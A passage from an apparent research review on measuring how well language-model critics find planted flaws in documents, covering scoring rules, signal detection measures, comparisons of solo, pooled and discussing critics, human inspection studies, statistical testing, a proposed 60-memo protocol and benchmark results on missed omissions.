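| Remove them | 34% | 24% |
| Count them as correct | 44% | 47% |

The second review lowers precision under two of the rules and raises it under the third. (Song's own figures, averaged text by text, are 30% and 17%.) For pooled critique, removing duplicates makes the most sense, because a repeat adds nothing new but isn't a mistake. This may still slightly understate the pair's precision. Song's count of repeats covers only planted errors, so a false complaint made by both reviews would still count twice.

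Researchers also need a rule for calls that fail. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song excluded 14 calls that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. Eight came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when it reviewed the texts without seeing the original request. Hiding the request raised this model's F1 by 3.0 percentage points with the failed calls excluded, but by only 0.9 points if they count as reviews that found nothing. Liu instead counts a missing verdict as a miss if the requirement is violated and as a false alarm if it is not.

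### From counts to rates

After matching, researchers choose a measure, and their choice can decide whether solo or group review looks better. In an invented test of 100 policy clauses, 20 contain one planted flaw each and 80 are known to be clean. A solo critic flags 16 clauses, 12 flawed and 4 clean. A group flags 28, 16 flawed and 12 clean. In this example, every flag on a flawed clause names the right flaw.

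| Measure | Calculation | Solo | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *H* | flawed clauses flagged ÷ all flawed clauses | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | clean clauses flagged ÷ all clean clauses | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Precision, *P* | flawed clauses flagged ÷ all flagged clauses | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| F1 | 2*PH* ÷ (*P* + *H*) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| F2 | 5*PH* ÷ (4*P* + *H*) | 0.625 | 0.741 |
| Balanced accuracy | (*H* + 1 − *F*) ÷ 2 | 0.775 | 0.825 |
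| Discrimination, *d′* | *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Threshold, *c* | −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] | 0.70 | 0.10 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is low whenever either is low. F2 combines the same two numbers but gives more weight to detection rate, which suits a setting where a missed flaw is worse than a wasted check. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed clauses that the critic catches and the share of clean clauses that it leaves alone.

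The group scores higher on F2 and balanced accuracy, the solo critic scores higher on precision, and they tie on F1. Someone could make either arrangement look better by choosing which of these standard measures to report. *H* and *F* are therefore worth checking separately, since all the other measures can be calculated from them and the numbers of flawed and clean items.

Many studies can't report *F*, because it requires a count of clean items. The clauses provide one, but a free-form list of problems in a long paper does not. Suppose a critic makes five false complaints, each about a different sentence, in a paper with 300 clean sentences. Its false-alarm rate is about 1.7% if the items are sentences and 100% if the item is the whole paper. Balanced accuracy and *d′* also depend on the choice of item. F1 doesn't need a count of clean items, so researchers can use it for open reviews,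 but the problems with natural flaws and duplicates then apply to it.

### When flaws are rare

One in five clauses in the example is flawed, which is probably far more than in a real document that someone has already edited. If *p* is the share of items with a flaw, then

precision = *pH* ÷ [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

Suppose the same two arrangements review 1,000 clauses, of which 20, or 2%, are flawed. The solo critic still catches 12, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 clean clauses. Those 49 false alarms lower its precision from 0.75 to about 0.20. The group catches 16 and raises 147 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.10. Its four extra detections therefore come with 98 more false alarms that somebody has to check. The two also no longer tie on F1, which is about 0.30 for the solo critic and 0.17 for the group. Balanced accuracy doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on how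 common the flaws are.

Liu makes the same calculation with measured rates. If 37% of cases were defective, as in the credit memos, 97% of a single Claude Haiku 5.5 agent's flags would be correct. That share would fall to 77% if 5% of cases were defective, and to 56% if 2% were. For Qwen3.5 9B, a much weaker model from Alibaba, the three figures are 69%, 17% and 7%. These projections assume that *H* and *F* stay the same when flaws become rare, which can't be known without a test.

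Precision measured on a text full of planted flaws is a poor guide to how many complaints will be worth reading in practice. Even a precision of 0.10 may be acceptable if missing a flaw is far worse than making a needless check.

### Flagging more and discriminating better

A group can raise its detection rate by getting better at telling flawed clauses from clean ones, or simply by flagging more clauses. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects.

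The theory treats a critic as if it gave every clause a suspicion score and flagged those above some threshold. Flawed clauses get higher scores on average, but the scores of flawed and sound clauses overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models decide to act, explains that *d′* is the distance between the two distributions of scores in units of their spread. The threshold *c* is measured from the midpoint between them. A critic with a positive *c* is cautious, and lowering *c* makes it flag more readily.

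Researchers can't see either score, but they can use the model to estimate both quantities from *H* and *F*. The function *z*, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For the solo critic, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, so *d′* is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. For the group, *d′* is 0.842 + 1.036, or about 1.88. The two sets of scores are therefore about equally far apart in both cases, but *c* is 0.70 for the solo critic and 0.10 for the group.

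On this reading, the group mainly flags clauses more readily than the solo critic does. Under the model, if the solo critic lowered its threshold until it also raised 12 false alarms, it would catch about 16 of the 20 flawed clauses, the same as the group. Telling one critic to report anything doubtful might achieve this without adding another. The group scores higher on balanced accuracy, even though it discriminates no better, because under these assumptions the score is highest when *c* is 0 and the group's threshold is closer to that point.

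Chen and colleagues used these measures on the restaurant recommendations. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work, while leaving the recommendation and the evidence unchanged. As the assistant's account of its checking grew longer, the most strongly affected model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Counting only caught errors would not have revealed this change, because detection was close to 100% throughout.

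The researchers interpret this as a shift in the threshold, which is plausible but hard to confirm when the detection rate is so high. When *H* has no room to rise, every additional false alarm lowers both *d′* and *c*, so the formulas can't cleanly separate a more suspicious critic from a less discerning one. Testing the interpretation requires flaws that the critic sometimes misses.

### What *d′* takes for granted

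The formula for *d′* assumes that the scores of flawed and clean items both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the critic keeps one threshold throughout. Liu notes that a single pair of *H* and *F* isn't enough to test whether the spreads are equal. The spreads may well differ in a review, since some planted flaws are blatant and others subtle, while clean clauses may all look much alike.

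*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in a different task. Three small models answered factual questions, and each answer's score was the probability the model gave it. Because this score allows many thresholds, Cacioli could plot *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). Equal spreads would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. The slope may differ for critics of documents, but this result is a reason not to assume that it is 1.

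The slope can change the conclusion. Suppose it is 0.6 in the policy example. As the solo critic lowers its threshold, *z*(*H*) then rises by only 0.6 for every 1 that *z*(*F*) rises. At the group's false-alarm rate of 15%, the solo critic would catch about 73% of the flawed clauses. The group catches 80%, so it would discriminate better, even though the usual formula gives the two arrangements almost the same *d′*.

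Pooled critique also fits poorly with the assumption of a single threshold. If a program flags a clause whenever any of three critics objects, the result depends on three thresholds, each applied to a different set of scores. Researchers can still calculate *d′* for the pool, but it summarises the results without describing how the pool reached them.

Small tests make the scores less certain. One more false alarm by the solo critic would lower its *d′* from 1.90 to 1.79, a bigger change than the difference between the two arrangements. The formula also gives no finite score when a critic flags no clean items or catches every flaw, because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. Chen and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a flag to each count and one item to each total. Liu leaves out the one model whose single agent flagged no clean cases.

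If critics report their confidence in each finding, researchers can avoid assuming normal distributions. They can count only the most confident findings, then gradually add less confident ones, and plot *H* against *F* at each step. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Cacioli reports this area alongside the measures that assume normal distributions.

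Liu gets a similar curve from plain verdicts by running the same critic three times. The strictest rule flags a requirement only when all three runs object, a looser one requires two objections, and the loosest requires one. Each rule has its own *H* and *F*, and a line through the three points shows roughly what one model can achieve with repeated runs. If a group catches more flaws than this line predicts at the group's false-alarm rate, the improvement is not just the result of a lower threshold for flagging.

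## Which comparison isolates the effect of a second critic?

Suppose three critics discuss the housing memo and report the conflicting income limits, which a solo critic missed. The discussion may have helped, but the three critics also had more chances to notice the conflict. One of them may be a stronger model than the solo critic, or each may have had a narrower task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare arrangements on the same texts, changing only one thing at a time.

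### Six arrangements

In this table, *k* is the number of critics, and every arrangement except solo critique merges its critics' final reports into one list.

| Arrangement | How it works | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo critique | One model reviews the text in one call | | |
| Pooled critique, one model | The same model reviews the text *k* times in fresh sessions | Solo critique | A second look |
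| Pooled critique, several models | *k* different models review the text separately | *k* reviews by each of those models | A different model |
| Divided critique | *k* agents on one model each check their own share | Pooled critique, one model | Division of the work |
| Discussing group | *k* agents on one model read one another's reports, then write final ones | Silent group | Communication |
| Silent group | The same agents take just as many turns, but each sees only its own earlier report | Pooled critique, one model | Revising one's own report |

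Without the silent group, we can't credit a result to discussion, because an agent in a discussing group also gets another turn and may notice a flaw just by rereading the memo. Suppose three separate reports together catch 70 flaws, the silent group catches 80 and the discussing group catches 85. The discussing group catches 15 more flaws than the separate reports, but only 5 of those come from the messages.

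Comparing a pool with one of its own members also shows very little, because the pool includes everything that member reported and so can't catch fewer flaws. Song notes that any two imperfect critics that don't find exactly the same errors will together find more than either one alone. The useful comparison is between two pools of the same size.

The effect of dividing critique is hard to isolate because designers who divide the work usually change the instructions too. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students worked in teams of three. Some teams used their own judgement or a checklist to look for all kinds of faults. In other teams, each reviewer had a systematic technique for finding one class of fault. If the teams with divided duties do better, the cause could be the division or the techniques. Liu avoids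 this problem by giving each agent its share of the requirements in the same words that the solo agent receives, with no added roles.

### What human inspections show about meetings

Researchers who study human groups have faced the same problem. Their fair baseline for a meeting is a *nominal team*, which is the same people working separately, with their findings combined into one list.

Much of the evidence comes from software inspections, in which reviewers read a design or a program separately and then meet to discuss it. Votta (1993), in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, studied 20 design inspections at AT&T (50 by one later account) and calculated what share of the faults first came up at the meeting. The average was about 5%. In a later study of code inspections at the same company, the average was 33%, though the share ranged from zero in many meetings to as much as 80% in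 some.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for the reason in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. They learned from developers that some reviewers searched for faults before the meeting and used it to report them, while others only familiarised themselves with the code beforehand and searched at the meeting. A high figure for faults found at the meeting may therefore mean only that reviewers postponed their search. The same could happen with language models. If the first prompt asks for a quick impression, the discussion that follows will look productive.

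They also went back to the field notes from the code inspections. In the 40% of inspections with detailed enough notes, only 30% of the faults first found at a meeting came from a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others just because they looked at the code a second time. This measure is rough, since something said early in a meeting can help a reviewer notice a fault much later.

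McCarthy and colleagues tested the idea in a 1995 experiment with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two software specifications, with 42 and 26 known natural faults. Some teams searched separately and then met. Others only read the document before the meeting, without taking notes. A third set never met, and its members searched alone again in the second session, much like a silent group. Each session lasted up to two and a half hours.

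Teams that never met found 46% of the faults on average, compared with 23% for teams that searched and then met, and 19% for teams that only read beforehand and searched at the meeting. These averages exaggerate the difference. One team dropped out, leaving only 13 results, and four of the five results without a meeting came from the specification whose faults were easier to find. On that specification, the teams that never met averaged 47%, while the one team that searched before meeting found 29% and the one that searched only at the meeting found 38%. On the harder specification, the figures were 42% (from a single team), 23% and 15%. The teams that never met did best on both specifications, but a few unusually good teams could have produced this result.

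A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* covers 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. It compares the combined list of defects each team's members found alone with the list the team produced after its meeting. The combined lists contained significantly more defects at every level of severity. However, a meeting can also remove false complaints, and a count of real defects doesn't measure that benefit.

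Pooling can also work with whole teams. In *N-fold inspection*, which Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai described in 1990, several teams inspect the same document independently, and one moderator merges their lists of faults and removes duplicates. *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) tested the method by giving nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults. Individual inspections had a low detection rate, and combining them helped. But nine teams take nine times as much effort as one, so the result shows that extra inspections are useful, but not that N-fold inspection is the best use of the same effort.

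*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports on 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler. For each piece of code, the researchers randomly assigned one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. Neither team size nor the number of teams significantly changed how many defects the inspections found, though some combinations made the inspections take much longer.

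This doesn't prove that extra reviewers are useless. Porter and colleagues didn't know how many defects each piece of code contained, so they counted defects found per thousand lines, a measure they call inaccurate. Each piece of code also went through only one arrangement, so any effect of the arrangement couldn't be separated from differences in the code. Researchers who test language models can avoid both problems by planting the flaws and having every arrangement review the same text, because a model in a fresh session retains nothing from earlier reviews.

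### Equal calls, equal tokens and unequal models

Two arrangements with the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. Suppose a memo has 1,500 tokens and each report has 500. A solo review then uses 2,000 tokens, and six solo reviews use 12,000. Three agents that each write a report, read all three and write a final report also make six calls. Each agent uses 2,000 tokens in its first turn. In its second turn it uses 3,500, because it reads the memo and all three reports before writing. The total is 16,500 tokens, enough for eight solo reviews.

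Matching the number of calls can also give the single agent more tokens than the group. In Liu's test with credit memos, three agents that divided the requirements used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as a single review by one agent, since each read the whole memo but reported on only two requirements. Three full reviews by one agent used about three times as many, or about a third more than the group.

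Matching the number of calls gives each arrangement the same number of chances to notice a flaw, while matching the number of tokens comes closer to matching cost. Researchers should report both comparisons and count the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Liu describes a study by Tran and Kiela (2026) that gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens. The single agent did better on average, but the task was answering questions, not finding flaws.

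Comparing equal numbers of reviews doesn't isolate the effect of a second critic if the second model is better than the first. Suppose model A catches each flaw 40% of the time, model B catches it 60% of the time, and the reviews are independent. Two reviews by A catch 64% of the flaws, since they miss a flaw only when both fail (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). One review by each catches 76%, and two reviews by B catch 84%, so the gain over two reviews by A comes from B's higher catch rate rather than from using different models.

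Now suppose that A catches 80% of numerical flaws and 20% of logical ones, while B does the reverse, and the text has equally many of both. Each model alone catches half of the flaws. Two reviews by either model catch 66%, while one review by each catches 84%, because each model tends to catch the flaws that the other misses.

If reviews are independent, and A misses a particular flaw with probability *u* and B misses it with probability *v*, the mixed pair misses it with probability *uv*. This is never more than the average of *u*² and *v*², the probabilities for the two same-model pairs. A mixed pair will therefore always do at least as well as the average of the same-model pairs, so it has to beat the better of those pairs to show that the difference between the models matters.

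Song's experiment shows why both comparisons are necessary. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the texts, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude matched 64. But on the 29 texts where Song could also test two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The 95% interval for that difference runs from the mixed pair being 2 percentage points worse to 10 points better, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The two models also ran in different coding tools, each with its own built-in instructions, which could have affected the results.

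### When is a difference more than luck?

Suppose a solo critic catches 70 of 150 planted flaws and a group catches 85. These totals don't show how strong the evidence is, because they can come from very different results:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the flaw | 60 | 25 |
| Only the group catches it | 25 | 60 |
| Only the solo critic catches it | 10 | 45 |
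| Neither catches it | 55 | 20 |
| McNemar's statistic | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| *p*-value | about 0.01 | about 0.14 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the flaws that one arrangement catches and the other misses. If the two are equally good, each of these flaws is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* flaws that only the group catches and *c* that only the solo critic catches, the statistic is

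(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

In the left column, the statistic is 15² ÷ 35 = 6.4. If the arrangements were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time (an exact calculation gives 1.7%). In the right column, the group is also 15 flaws ahead, but the statistic is 15² ÷ 105 = 2.1, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Similarly, 60 heads in 105 coin tosses is much less surprising than 25 in 35.

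### Flaws in the same document are not independent

The test treats the 150 flaws as independent. But if there are five in each document, one confusing document or one failed call can make a critic miss all five. These problems may not affect the arrangements equally. In Liu's design, the solo agent loses six verdicts when a call fails, while an agent in the team loses only two.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the results within a document are. It is 0 if flaws in the same document are no more alike than flaws in different ones, and 1 if a critic always catches all of a document's flaws or none. With *n* flaws in total, *m* per document and a correlation of *ρ*, the flaws carry about as much information as

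*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. For 150 flaws, five per document and a correlation of 0.2, this is 150 ÷ 1.8, or about 83. If the same correlation applies to the differences between the two arrangements, McNemar's statistic in the left column falls from 6.4 to about 3.6, and the *p*-value rises from about 0.01 to about 0.06.

Adding documents helps much more than adding flaws to each document. With 300 flaws in total, 30 documents with ten flaws each provide about as much information as 107 independent flaws, while 60 documents with five flaws each provide about as much as 167.

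Researchers can account for this correlation without estimating it if they resample whole documents. A program draws 30 documents at random from the original 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of a document's flaws together, with every arrangement's results on them, and calculates the difference in detection rate. The program repeats this thousands of times (Liu used 5,000 resamples), and the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the true difference.

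Resampling documents doesn't show how much the results would change if the models reviewed the same texts again. Song had Claude review the 30 texts three times with the same prompt, and it matched 56, 37 and then 29 of the 150 errors. Song can't check these records against the model's raw output. The first and third runs differed by 27 errors even though the arrangement was the same, so a similar gap between single runs of two arrangements could also be due to chance. Researchers should therefore run each arrangement more than once.

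They should also decide before the test what they will compare. With six arrangements and several measures, at least one difference will probably look significant by chance. Song chose the comparison between pairs after collecting the data. The headline figures, 57% for the mixed pair and 43% for two reviews by Claude, come from the first run, and each is the highest for its arrangement across the three runs. The lowest were 45% and 30%, respectively.

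Before testing each family of models, Liu fixed the memos, prompts, predictions and analysis code and recorded a hash of the files, a short code that would reveal any later change. Each family had four main tests, so Liu used 98.75% intervals for them instead of 95% ones to keep the chance of any false positive among the four at 5% or less.

### A protocol for 60 policy memos

The following test compares all six arrangements. It needs 60 memos, three models from different developers, and a few people to check the texts and the scoring.

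1. Write 60 two-page memos on different policies. Each should include eligibility rules, an exception, a cost calculation, some evidence and a stated aim. Two people read every memo and correct any flaws they find.

2. Pick 30 memos at random and plant five flaws in each, one of every kind from the housing memo: a contradiction, an arithmetic error, an unsupported causal claim, a missing exception and a rule that defeats its aim. Record where each flaw is and what is wrong. Two people who didn't plant the flaws confirm them, and the researcher replaces any that they dispute. The other 30 memos get five harmless changes in wording, so that signs of editing don't give the flaws away.

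3. Write one prompt that describes the five kinds of flaw and asks for every instance, with a quotation and an explanation. It shouldn't say how many flaws there are or that some memos are clean. Try the three models on ten extra memos, and call the strongest one model A.

4. Write down the rules before the main test. A finding counts as a detection only if it identifies both the place and the error. A failed call gets one retry and then counts as a review with no findings. The two main comparisons are three models against model A alone, and the discussing group against the silent group. Save the rules, memos, prompts and code, and publish a hash of the files.

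5. Have each model review every memo six times in fresh sessions. The average of model A's six reviews gives the result for solo critique, and all six together form the one-model pool. For the mixed pool, take two reviews from each model and average the results over every possible choice.

6. For divided critique, run three agents on model A. One looks for contradictions and arithmetic errors, another for unsupported causal claims, and another for missing exceptions and rules that defeat their aim. The prompt describes these flaws in the same words as before. Each agent reviews the memo twice, which makes six calls.

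7. For both groups, use three of model A's six reviews as the first turns. In the discussing group, each agent receives the memo and all three reports, then writes a final report. In the silent group, each agent receives the memo and only its own report, with the same request. Each group has then used six calls, and the groups differ only in what their agents read before the final turn. Run both groups again with model A's other three reviews, and average the two runs.

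8. Merge the reports and remove duplicates by the same rule everywhere. For the two groups, merge only the final reports. A language model can do the first round of matching, while two people who don't know which arrangement produced each finding check a random sample. They also judge every distinct complaint about the clean memos, because some may point to natural flaws that everyone overlooked.

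9. Resample the 30 flawed memos to get intervals for differences in detection rate, and the 30 clean memos to get intervals for differences in false complaints per memo. With two main comparisons, use 97.5% intervals. Treat all other comparisons as exploratory.

10. Record the tokens used in every call. Plot the detection rate for pools of one to six reviews by model A against the tokens they use, then add the other arrangements to the plot. If a group used more tokens than the six reviews did, run more reviews by model A until the totals match.

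This takes 36 calls per memo, or 2,160 in total, before any retries or extra reviews. The test can detect large differences but not small ones. If two arrangements disagree on 35 of the 150 flaws and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the 97.5% interval extends about 12 percentage points on either side of the measured difference. A true gain of 12 points would then reach significance only about half the time, and halving the interval would take about four times as many memos. An arrangement that raises no false alarms on the 30 clean memos could still raise them on almost 10% of clean memos in the long run.

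## How many planted flaws does one model find, and does it miss its own?

How much a second critic can add depends on how much the first one misses. Published tests of single models give very different results, even when all use scientific writing. Xi and colleagues used 713 test items, each a copy of a conference paper with one planted claim-breaking error, and let critics return up to ten excerpts, ranked by importance. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models plant errors in machine learning papers, with more than ten valid errors per paper, and counted everything a critic reported. In *SciReview*, experts planted a few errors in each text. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 conference submissions and asked two models for ordinary peer reviews, then repeated the test with a prompt that told the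 models to cross-check numbers, tables and figures.

| Test | Critic | Task | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5 | Whole paper, top finding only | 9.0% |
| | | Whole paper, top three findings | 19.2% |
| | | Whole paper, up to ten findings | 39.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | GPT 5 | Whole paper, all findings | 51.4% |
| *SciReview* | GPT-5.4 | Research text by an expert | 62% |
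| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, averaged | Ordinary peer review | 12.1% |
| | | Peer review with cross-checking | 22.2% |

For the first three tests, the table shows the model with the highest detection rate. Litvak's best single system had a higher rate than any of these models, finding 71 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

### Why the rates differ

Detection rates differ partly because some models return more findings. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT 5 typically returned nine excerpts per paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four. If only the top three count, GPT 5 finds 19.2% of the planted errors and Gemini 15.7%. If all of them count, the rates are 39.1% and 19.8%. Most of GPT 5's lead therefore comes from findings further down its list, so a reader has to go through more excerpts to benefit from it. Dividing the average number of excerpts by the detection rate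 gives about 22 excerpts for each planted error GPT 5 finds and about 19 for Gemini. These figures may overstate the wasted effort, because some of the other excerpts may point to flaws that were not planted.

Tu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they gave models single sections of papers, each with about one planted error. When limited to one finding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 46% of the errors, and 51% of its findings matched a planted error. With no limit, it caught 82% of the errors, but only 21% of its findings matched one.

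*SciReview* also includes a stricter score, in which a single false finding disqualifies the whole review. Under this rule, GPT-5.4's average detection rate drops from 62% to 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores 45%, and experts rated its reviews highest overall. An editor who has to check every finding might well prefer Gemini, even though GPT-5.4 finds more flaws.

The share of planted flaws found depends about as much on which model planted them as on which model looks for them. In the whole-paper test by Tu and colleagues, GPT 5 found 72% of the errors that GPT 5 had planted but only 37% of those planted by GLM-4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 58% and 31% of the same two sets. Both critics would have scored nearly twice as high on a benchmark containing only GPT 5's errors as on one containing only GLM-4.6's.

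GPT 5's errors were unusually easy to find in this test, but in Xi and colleagues' test every critic found a smaller share of GPT 5's errors than of Gemini's. The most likely reason is the difficulty filter, which removed a much larger share of GPT 5's errors than of Gemini's.

The length of the text may also affect how many errors a model finds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found about 39% of the errors that GPT 5 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had planted in whole papers, compared with 82% in single sections, where the same two models had planted most of the errors. The papers and the matcher also differed between the two tests, so length may explain only part of the gap.

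Alharbi's low rates have two other explanations. The models were old for a test published in August 2026, as this version of Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024. The first prompt also asked for a general review with a score, strengths and weaknesses, which a model can write reasonably well without comparing the abstract with the tables. The cross-checking instruction nearly doubled detection, from 12.1% to 22.2%. The scores in the ordinary reviews did not help identify weak papers. Working from the text alone, both models gave papers that the conference had clearly rejected about 7 out of 10, much the same as the clearly accepted ones, while human reviewers had given the rejected papers an average of 3.4.

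Training can quickly raise a model's detection rate. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,161 examples of planted errors. With one finding allowed per section, its detection rate rose from 14% to 52%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 48%. But the models that planted the test errors also planted errors in the training set, so Qwen may have learned to recognise how those models write errors, which would be little help in finding the mistakes people make.

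### Which flaws do models miss?

Alharbi's models did best on flaws visible within a single sentence. One such flaw adds "(p = 0.08)" to a claim that a method is significantly better than its baseline, although significance usually requires a value below 0.05. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of these statistical errors and Qwen2.5-VL caught 28%. When a number in the abstract contradicted the results, Pixtral-Large caught the error 36% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

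These results suggest that a flaw is harder to find when the critic has to compare distant passages, but the evidence from newer models is weaker. Tu and colleagues marked the errors that a critic could find only by comparing sections. In a single pass over GPT 5's errors, GPT 5 found 64% of the marked errors and 68% of all errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 50% and 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on o4-mini's errors, did better on the marked errors, finding 54% of them and 35% of all errors.

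Tu and colleagues conclude that exaggeration is generally harder to detect than faulty logic. GPT 5 found 78% of the errors in a method's logic but only 45% of the passages that used biased rhetoric, such as an unjustified claim that a method dominates its rivals. Whether a claim is exaggerated is partly a matter of judgement, and confident language is common in the papers that models learn from. Claude showed the opposite pattern, finding 46% of the rhetorical errors and 34% of the logical ones. Errors in abstracts were the hardest for every critic to find, perhaps because a summary leaves out the details that would expose a false claim.

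For the two models Alharbi tested, the odds of catching an error were about 1.5 times as high when they received only the text as when they also received the figures. Neither model reliably checked a claim against the figure it described. Half of the text-only reviews commented on figures the models had not received.

### Omissions

Suppose someone deletes the exception for pensioners from paragraph 7 of the housing memo. Every remaining sentence is still correct, so the critic has no faulty passage to quote and can find the flaw only by working out that an exception is missing.

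In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this problem. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. A file-comparison program can do this perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on code changes.

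When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores on omissions were lower by 56.9% on average. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it is to find missing lines than added ones, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset. A model can notice a line about Hogwarts in an old poem without seeing the original, but it needs the original to notice that a line is missing.

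Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of its input, because a gap contains no words to attend to. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, which supports this idea. A reviewer can't add such markers without first finding the omissions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Medical software now listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, and a second model often checks each note against the transcript. To test such critics, the researchers listed the facts that each transcript established and prepared a clean note containing them. They then made a flawed copy by removing, adding or altering one fact. After excluding five pairs, they had 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations.

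Planting an omission was harder than deleting a sentence. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove a fact completely, a panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The first measure is how often a critic gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean copy, with ties counted as half. A critic that guesses gets 50%. Eight versions of the critic got 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions.

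In practice, a critic sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The simplest critic checked only whether the transcript supported the note. It flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the clean ones. When also told to check for missing information, it flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but 32% of the clean ones. The instruction mostly lowered the critic's threshold for flagging. Asking the critic eight times and combining the answers didn't produce a usable detector either.

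The critic did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions that have definite answers, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" Fox and colleagues built this procedure as a series of model calls. A program that automatically rewrites prompts also produced a single prompt that uses the same procedure.

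| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary critic that gives scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, several calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, one call with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods still miss most omissions. They also fail when a fact is missing from the section where a doctor would look for it but is restated elsewhere in the note.

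The quality of the list also matters. One critic listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover all of them. It flagged almost 99% of clean notes, because no real note contains everything said in a consultation. Its underlying scores were much more informative than its flags, with the flawed note scoring below its clean copy in 82% of the omission pairs.

These results call for caution. The list-and-check method resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the test, which could give it an advantage, though the critic with 62 facts did well using different prompts. The researchers settled on the flagging rules for both list-and-check methods after the main run. A physician who didn't know which method had given which answer agreed with the multi-call method on each of ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary critic, but that physician was also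 an author. The researchers also use an ordinary critic in their own production system.

The eight ordinary critics all used the same OpenAI model with its reasoning turned off. Fox and colleagues also tried two of the prompts on a Gemini model whose reasoning can't be turned off. Omissions were still much harder to catch than additions, but with one of the prompts, the model flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and no more than 4% of the clean ones. Today's reasoning models may therefore miss fewer omissions than the main results suggest.

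People don't necessarily have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is rough because the task was different.

A reviewer of the housing memo could use the list-and-check method, but would need a source for the list. If the city has a register of the groups that the subsidy should cover, a critic can check the memo for each one. Without a register, the critic needs outside knowledge that pensioners don't receive payslips. Some documents follow conventions that supply such a list. In a single pass, the critics that Tu and colleagues tested found missing ethical disclosures about as often as other errors, perhaps because machine learning papers often contain such disclosures, so models look for them.

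### Does a model miss its own flaws?

In the results of Xi and colleagues, GPT 5 shows no particular tendency to miss its own errors. It found 44% of the errors planted by Gemini and only 31% of those it had planted itself, a relative drop of 30%. But GPT 5's errors were harder for the other models too, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4 fell by between 26% and 38%.

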